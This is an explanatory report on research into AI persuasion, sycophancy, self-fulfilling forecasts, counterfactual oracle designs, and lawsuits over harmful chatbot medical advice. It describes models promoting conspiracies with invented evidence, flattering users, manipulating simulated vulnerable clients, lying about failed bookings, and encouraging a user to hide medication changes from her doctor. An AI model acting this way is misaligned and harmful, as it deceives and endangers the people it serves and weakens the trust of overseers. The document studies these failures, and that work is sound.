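Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change what people think of real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country's election. In the United States, the model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In Canada and Poland, it moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade, which may explain why they were harder to move. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so disclosure does not remove the effect.

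*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled humans, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
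| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't make them significantly more persuasive. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

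All of these conversations took place in writing between strangers, which favors an AI system that can write 300 words in a second. A friend, or a canvasser speaking face to face, might be much more persuasive than these results suggest.

### Conspiracy theories, in both directions

In the best-known experiment on changing minds with AI, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with evidence that addressed their own reasons (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*). Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence.

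In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and reported that the results hardly changed.

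Replications are better evidence than the reanalysis that the effect is real. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. *Just the facts*, by the original team, tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* found that the method also works on new theories, testing it on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump.

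But the same skill can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. Nine in ten of the theories were false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
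|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, their confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then arranged a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

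The correction also worked on average, leaving people less convinced of the theory than at the start. This suggests the new beliefs had not taken firm hold, but the correction came immediately, from a system that could rebut the exact claims they had heard. Someone a chatbot misleads at home may never get a correction. Compared with people who had heard the case against a conspiracy, those who had heard the case for it rated the AI's arguments more highly and, with the unsafeguarded model, came to trust AI more.

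Arguing for the truth had one advantage in the first of these experiments. Arguments against the conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. Newer models can also refuse to help, and GPT-5.2 almost never agreed to promote a conspiracy theory.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results cast doubt on what many people expected before these experiments: that AI would persuade by working out each person's weaknesses, and that the largest models would be much better at it than others.

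| Change to the model or its instructions | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

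The first two rows describe post-training, the training and selection that developers add after a model has learned from a large body of text. With the second method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to keep persuasive AI from people with modest budgets.

Personal information had a small effect in the political experiments, but tailored arguments changed many more decisions in the stock-picking experiment by Rahman and colleagues. This may be because participants had little reason to prefer one stock to another, whereas most people already have some view on immigration or taxes. A chatbot given no personal information still adapts to what a person writes, so both groups in the political experiments received some tailoring.

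Most of the changes that made the model more persuasive also led it to make more factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among models post-trained by a commercial developer. In the later contest with humans, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

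We can't be sure that the claims themselves persuade people. A longer list of claims may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or it may simply look like a strong case.

The models' claims also became less accurate as their number grew. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under other instructions but only 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods produced a shift of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

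Lying doesn't seem to have made these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* experiments, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth. A simpler explanation for the models' false claims is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of good ones.

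An instruction to be accurate reduced the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two thirds but barely affected debunking, partly because someone arguing for a false theory has few true facts to use. Most political questions have real arguments on both sides, so a model can argue one side at length without inventing anything.

People can't be relied on to notice when a conversation partner makes false claims. In the contest with humans, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

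How often a model uses manipulative tactics is also a poor guide to its influence. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The frequency of these tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Removing the tactics makes a model more honest, but may not make it less persuasive.

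### Sycophancy: influence that confirms

A model can also influence people by agreeing with them. Someone who is half convinced that a friend treated them badly may end the friendship after a model agrees that they are right to be angry. A persuasion experiment could easily miss this effect because the person already leaned toward the view that the model supported.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. Reddit users can misjudge these cases, but they are unlikely to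 have been wrong about half of them.

Approval is weak evidence that you are right if the adviser often gives it to people who are wrong. Suppose you think it equally likely that you were right or wrong in a family argument. A candid friend would take your side 90% of the time if you were right and 10% of the time if you were wrong, so the friend's support should make you 90% sure you were right. If a model takes your side 90% of the time when you are right and 51% of the time when you are wrong, its support should make you only about 64% sure. Someone who gives the model's support the same weight as the friend's will be much too confident.

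Cheng and colleagues had 800 adults discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one more likely to disagree. People who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people believed a human had written it.

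Every participant received either a flattering or a candid reply, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from candour making them sorry. The researchers also recorded what people were willing to do, not whether anybody apologised. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that the effect may arise in part because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view.

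People trusted the sycophantic model more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its quality higher (by 9%, according to the preprint). Training that rewards a model for pleasing users can therefore make it a worse adviser.

Sycophancy may also affect people's other relationships over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Talking to a sycophantic AI about personal dilemmas made people feel good at the time, but did not make them feel closer to the people in their lives or humbler about their own views. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard people hold their friends and partners to.

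Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known trial of dependence on chatbots, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or by one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But heavier use may not have caused these differences, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may well talk to a chatbot for longer.

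People assigned to have personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial is weak evidence on whether ordinary use makes people dependent.

### From opinion to action

People often change their opinions without acting on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also get people to act. Models asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required people to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

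The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The two effects were not significantly correlated, but one experiment compared only 15 versions and the other only 8, too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation. More tellingly, the instruction to argue with facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

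This is probably because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Supporters don't need more facts to sign, but they may need to be asked. An AI can therefore affect events by asking supporters to act, even if it changes few opinions.

Conversation with AI can also raise money. In the last of the experiments that compared AI with human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7p. Talking to an AI did not increase gifts in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, but nobody had told that AI to raise money.

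Signing a petition or giving away a few pence takes little effort or money, so these experiments can't show whether an AI could persuade someone to leave a job. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would have to find people willing to discuss tax policy with a chatbot for nine minutes without pay. That may be the biggest obstacle, and those who most need persuading may be the least interested.

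The effects also fade. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month, and about a third of the effect on voters after slightly longer, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from the contest with human experts after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

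### Small shifts and close elections

A shift of two points helps a campaign less than it sounds, even in a close election. Suppose 10 million people vote and one candidate leads by 50,000. The other needs just over 25,000 of the leader's voters to switch. If 2 in 100 switch after talking to a chatbot, the campaign has to get about 1.25 million of the leader's supporters, roughly a quarter of them, to talk to it. It is also much easier to move someone two points on a 100-point scale than to change their vote, and the leader can run a chatbot too.

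The reply is stronger for an assistant that people already use. If half of the leader's 5 million voters ask it about the election, and its answers slightly favor one side, it needs to change only 1 in 100 of their votes. Nobody has to recruit these voters, and rival campaigns can't easily respond.

Fading also matters less when people return every day, because new conversations can renew an effect as it wears off. Most of the political experiments tested only one or a few conversations, so they provide little evidence about what months of slightly slanted answers would do.

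## Self-fulfilling answers and systems rewarded for how readers react

An AI system's answers can become slanted without anyone telling it to slant them if its reward depends on what happens after someone reads them. In Drexler's example, clients accepted advice more often when it left out the risks. The system doesn't need a plan to deceive anyone, or even any notion of a reader.

Rewarding approval is the obvious way to cause this problem, but rewarding accuracy can cause it too, because people respond to predictions.

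### A forecast that makes itself true

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe companies whose profits depend partly on what an oracle predicts. A company would earn *c* if nobody saw a forecast. Once investors and customers have read a forecast of *o*, it earns

0.7*c* + 0.6*o*.

Suppose *c* is 6. A forecast of 6 would have been right if nobody had read it, but publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would also be too low, because the company would then earn 8.88. A forecast *o* comes true only if *o* = 0.7*c* + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 1.75*c*, or 10.5.

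Anyone who compared that forecast with the company's accounts would call it perfect, although the company earned 4.5 more than it would have without the forecast. If designers reward an oracle for how accurate its forecasts are once published, training will push it towards 10.5.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. One of their examples is a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They distinguish two things that a forecaster might aim for. Let θ stand for the model's settings, *D*(θ) for the outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions, and ℓ for a measure of error. A model is performatively stable if

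θ_stable minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over outcomes *Z* from *D*(θ_stable),

which means that no other model would better predict the outcomes that this one brings about. It is performatively optimal if

θ_optimal minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over outcomes *Z* from *D*(θ),

which means that it has the lowest error when we judge every model on the outcomes that it brings about itself.

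For the company, a forecast of 10.5 meets both definitions. When the outcome involves chance, different forecasts can meet the two definitions, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and every five points added to the forecast add one point to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads 75%. But a forecast of about 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though the chance of heads is then only about 77%. Exaggerating makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

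Forecasters can reach a stable point without knowing this theory. If an engineer keeps replacing the company's forecast with the last observed profit, the forecast will go from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and eventually get very close to 10.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the error measure is well behaved and small changes to the model have limited effects on outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously from new data.

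A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster is only describing the world. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no efficient test can tell its predictions apart from what happens.

### When several forecasts would come true

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published, so accuracy alone can't settle which to publish. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and customers who read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula the researchers chose for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true.

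A proper scoring rule is a way of marking forecasts that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports their true expectation, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The quadratic rule, for example, doubles the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, then subtracts the squares of the probabilities given to each outcome. Applying it to the bank gives these scores:

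| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.89 |

A forecast that a bank run is certain scores highest. It slightly exaggerates the chance of a run, but it also makes one very likely. The scoring rule favours whichever outcome the forecast can make most predictable, not bank runs in particular, and with a different formula the reassuring forecast would score highest.

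Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the best-scoring forecast doesn't match the probabilities that result from it. For yes-or-no questions, designers can make this gap as small as they like if they know that the forecast has only a limited influence on events. They can't do this in general for questions with three or more possible outcomes. Closing the gap would make the forecaster honest, but it wouldn't ensure that the newspaper printed 10% rather than 90%.

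### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally a random event, called an erasure, hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down without a reward before people read the answer. Its reward is

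*I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a proper scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)².

The oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so an answer's effect on readers can't change the reward. The best answer is therefore the outcome the oracle would expect if nobody saw its prediction, which is 6 for the company.

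Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero when the forecasts stayed hidden, but not when people could read them, since a published forecast of 6 is still 1.8 too low. The design predicts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which is sometimes more useful to know than what will happen once people read it. For example, an officer deciding whether to evacuate a town wants to know how many people would drown without a warning.

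The design only works for questions that somebody can check while the answer stays hidden. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment during erasures. The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, and somebody has to go without that answer.

Users might respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, which would defeat the design. The first oracle's best answer would then be a prediction of what happens after people read the second oracle's answer, so the forecasts could influence events again.

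*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes another way to build a counterfactual oracle. The system chooses its output using a model of a world that its designers deliberately made different from the real one, then gives that same output in the real world.

### Choosing from a short list

Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe. It earns a separate reward for each answer, so it gains nothing from using one answer to set up a later one.

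People do read these answers, so the oracle can still make them come true. Suppose investors ask which of 20 shares will rise most this week, and the oracle's reward ranges from 1 if the share it names comes first to 0 if that share comes last. A large company's share will rise 5% whatever the oracle answers. A small company's share would rise 3%, but 7% if the oracle names it. Naming the small company earns the full reward, even though its share would have risen less than the large company's if the oracle hadn't named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

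Some answers are hard to judge even afterwards. If a foundation asks which research project to fund and then funds the one the oracle picks, it won't know whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out. The foundation can then compare the two results, but it has to pay for both projects.

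Safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose designers think any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If people can only judge the combined answer, both oracles might gain from producing a harmful 10-bit message that neither could have sent alone. The designers can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they ask for the second, but half an answer is often impossible to check.

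### Keeping the incentive out of training

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a Scientist AI that is meant never to acquire an incentive to influence its readers. It would learn from a fixed set of data and never receive a reward for what happens after it answers. Each question should have one correct probability given the data, so the system would have no equally good answers to choose between. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody saw the reply, without having to hide any real answers. A second copy could then estimate whether releasing the reply would cause harm.

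Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since explained how such a system would handle self-fulfilling predictions in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system would treat its own published answer as a possible cause of events and estimate what would follow from each answer it might give. Separate software would then look for an answer that would still be right after publication. If it found several, it would choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit.

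In the bank example, whoever writes the rules therefore chooses between a forecast of 10% and one of 90%. This is better than leaving the choice to an accident of training, because people can read a rule and object to it. But the published forecast is then partly a decision about what should happen to the bank.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even behind a safety filter. They group possible predictors by how well they score in training. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If at most one in a billion predictors in any group were dangerous, and training could make them at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

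Those numbers are only illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but haven't measured them. They also haven't fully specified how to turn ordinary text into the kind of data the system needs. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

### Training chatbots on approval

Developers of commercial chatbots have trained some systems on the kind of signal that Scientist AI is meant to avoid. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

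The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and it did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Removing ratings from training is therefore not enough to prevent flattery. If a company builds ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one users like best, it may select the most flattering, even if it trained none of them on approval. The rules for Scientist AI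 forbid both training on the effects versions have after release and selecting versions by those effects.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The change should help when people regret following flattering advice, but it still rewards the system for how readers react.

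An experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence of how rewarding a chatbot for approval affects it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three otherwise identical chatbots, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

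The version with the moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without hearts, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Only about 0.1% of messages usually get a heart, so even the larger increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbots' tone became noticeably more positive and bubbly. Their scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the highest weight.

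The heart predictor also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. Users often send one to end a conversation warmly, so too much training on hearts could make a chatbot keep closing its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues concluded that the moderate weight struck a healthy balance.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Training on those ratings could make such conversations more common.

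### From pleasing people to manipulating them

An earlier experiment with simulated users produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on ratings from other language models playing users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging some simulated therapy clients to use drugs or commit violence, because those clients had said they wanted to and rated encouragement highly.

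The model learned to do this even when only 2% of the clients rewarded harmful encouragement, and it treated the other 98% properly. Most clients would have disapproved of such encouragement, so the model earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart. The vulnerable clients' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the results held when the researchers removed such explicit descriptions.

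This makes the problem hard to find. A tester who talked to the model as an ordinary client would see good advice, and the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in another. A travel assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. After the researchers used another model to remove such conversations from its training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. The assistant had a booking tool, so it was not an answer-only system, but both tactics relied only on what it told users.

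These results show that rewarding a model for approval can teach it to manipulate people selectively, but they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Meta's experiment used real people and found milder effects, though serious harm to a small minority might not show up in its averages.

The worry about far more capable systems goes well beyond either result. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assumed the worst case, in which an oracle can find an answer that would lead people to release the oracle. The chatbots in these experiments learned which replies people like, and that requires much less knowledge of the world. Rewards based on thumbs and hearts also depend on how people react to a message rather than on later events, so they don't create the incentive to cause a bank run.

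A system might learn to manipulate people more patiently if its reward depended on a long conversation. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but the training was unstable and the models became no more harmful than those trained over one or two. They blamed the training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. Because they used a small model from 2024, their result is weak evidence of what the same incentive would do to a current one.

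## People harmed after acting on chatbot advice

People have died or suffered serious injuries after following a chatbot's advice. A few of these cases are well documented, but in most, no independent party has yet determined how much the advice contributed.

### What makes a case convincing

To judge whether a chatbot's advice harmed someone, we need to know what the chatbot wrote, what the person did next, what happened to them, what else could explain it, and who has checked these facts. People can misquote a chatbot, ignore its advice, or follow it and fall ill for an unrelated reason, so good evidence on one point doesn't make up for missing evidence on another.

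This section labels each statement by how well it is supported. A statement is *established* if an official, a court or the treating doctors recorded it from direct evidence. It is *reported* if a journalist or researcher checked it against records, or if it comes from a witness with no legal claim to pursue. It is *alleged* if it comes only from one side of a dispute.

Much of the detail about these cases comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers write them and choose which messages to quote. The quoted messages may be genuine and still mislead, for example if the chatbot told the user to see a doctor in hundreds of other messages.

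### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a Seattle software engineer with epilepsy, began to come off the epilepsy drug lamotrigine in January 2026, on a schedule that ChatGPT drew up. She died on or about 12 February, aged 31. According to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026), the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and an examination finds no other cause.

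The fullest account is The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). According to a Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), the newspaper obtained the woman's whole chat history, more than 270,000 messages over three years. It could therefore report what ChatGPT wrote from the messages themselves rather than from allegations.

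Wan had been on medical leave since 2021, after the drug she had relied on for years stopped working. Her seizures sometimes came more than once a day, and she rarely went out for fear of having one among strangers. She started using ChatGPT in 2023 for questions about relationships, insurance and disability benefits. By 2025 she was sending it more than 1,500 messages a week and calling her parents less often, according to *Девушка доверилась советам ChatGPT о приеме лекарств. Это стоило ей жизни* (2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article.

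The first drug she planned to take at a lower dose than her doctor prescribed was an antidepressant. ChatGPT suggested that she ask her doctor about alternatives and helped her write the request. The doctor, who runs a regional epilepsy centre, didn't know that a chatbot had helped with the message. He agreed to change the drug but warned that the dose she wanted was probably too low to work. ChatGPT then suggested that she accept his prescription and decide for herself how much to take. When she asked whether she could do this without telling him, it replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). It added that some doctors tacitly permit this, but several medical professionals told the newspaper that they had never heard of the practice.

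In November 2025 Amazon told Wan that it was cutting her job. She had until mid-February to find another if she wanted to stay in the United States. Over the previous year her doctors had reduced her seizures to a few a month, but she thought her seizure drug, lamotrigine, slowed her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. When she asked about taking less, ChatGPT at first recommended consulting a doctor, but over several hours of conversation it shifted to praising her for managing her own treatment, according to 凤凰网.

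She soon had trouble reading, and once found herself in bed with no memory of leaving the sofa. The episode resembled some of her earlier seizures, but ChatGPT explained the memory gap as a "low-power mode" before sleep. She raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. Some replies told her to talk to her doctors, but most did not.

According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), her parents' suit also alleges that ChatGPT advised her before an appointment on 29 January not to mention the reduction, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have revealed it. The newspaper's review of the logs supports part of this account, finding that ChatGPT had approved of her hiding the plan from her primary-care doctor.

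Wan seems to have followed the schedule. According to the complaint, the lamotrigine level in her blood was about a fifth of the minimum in the laboratory's usual range. Drug levels can change after death, but this one fits her messages.

It is harder to settle whether stopping the drug killed her. People with severe epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed. An often-quoted rate for people with uncontrolled seizures is one death per 150 people a year, or about 1 in 1,800 a month, so a death within weeks of stopping an effective drug is unlikely to be pure coincidence. But her parents would not have sued if she had lived, and the timing is weaker evidence in a case picked out because someone died. The drug's label warns against stopping abruptly. Her schedule was gradual, although the complaint alleges that ChatGPT later sped it up. Her doctor told the newspaper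 that, with her history, he would never have considered taking her off the drug.

She might also have stopped without any chatbot. Her father knew she had changed her own medication before, and she would have faced the same deadline for finding a job. ChatGPT looks much worse when compared with a *good* adviser. Suppose a firm recommendation to call her doctor had only a 2% chance of persuading her each time she raised a worry. Over 158 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 96%. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because someone who has ignored the recommendation fifty times will probably ignore it again, but ChatGPT clearly had many opportunities to change her mind.

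OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. He said newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, asking for missing context and giving clear next steps. Wan had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not withdraw from ChatGPT until 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died.

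### Scott Winters

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, survived and sued OpenAI in July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Nearly everything known about his case comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) and is therefore an allegation.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that several doctors had dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024, at first for questions about politics, geography and the Bible. In October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT explained when to seek medical attention and advised him to see a healthcare provider. From February 2025, it gave such advice less often as the conversations grew longer. Instead it offered treatment plans and told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood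 pressure.

When he then had repeated dizzy spells, ChatGPT allegedly told him that they were not yet serious and that he should stay at home in a recliner and move as little as possible. A couple of weeks later he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT answered that it was probably nothing dangerous. Within a day he was in intensive care with blood clots in both lungs (a pulmonary embolism). According to the complaint, his doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused it.

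That mechanism is plausible because long periods without moving raise the risk of clots, and groin tenderness can be a sign of one. But a man with dizzy spells might well spend weeks in a chair without being advised to. A court would want to know how much he moved before and after the advice, and what his relatives told him, since he also alleges that they urged him to get medical care.

Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. He also said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). This is partly fair, since Winters's illness and his experience with doctors came before the chatbot's answers. But an answer can be one of several causes and still change the outcome,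 and Pusateri didn't address in his reply whether these particular answers were good.

### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. According to The Verge Today's *Openai chatgpt wrongful death overdose* (2026), he had taken alcohol, kratom (a herbal supplement that can stimulate or sedate) and Xanax (an anti-anxiety drug). His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

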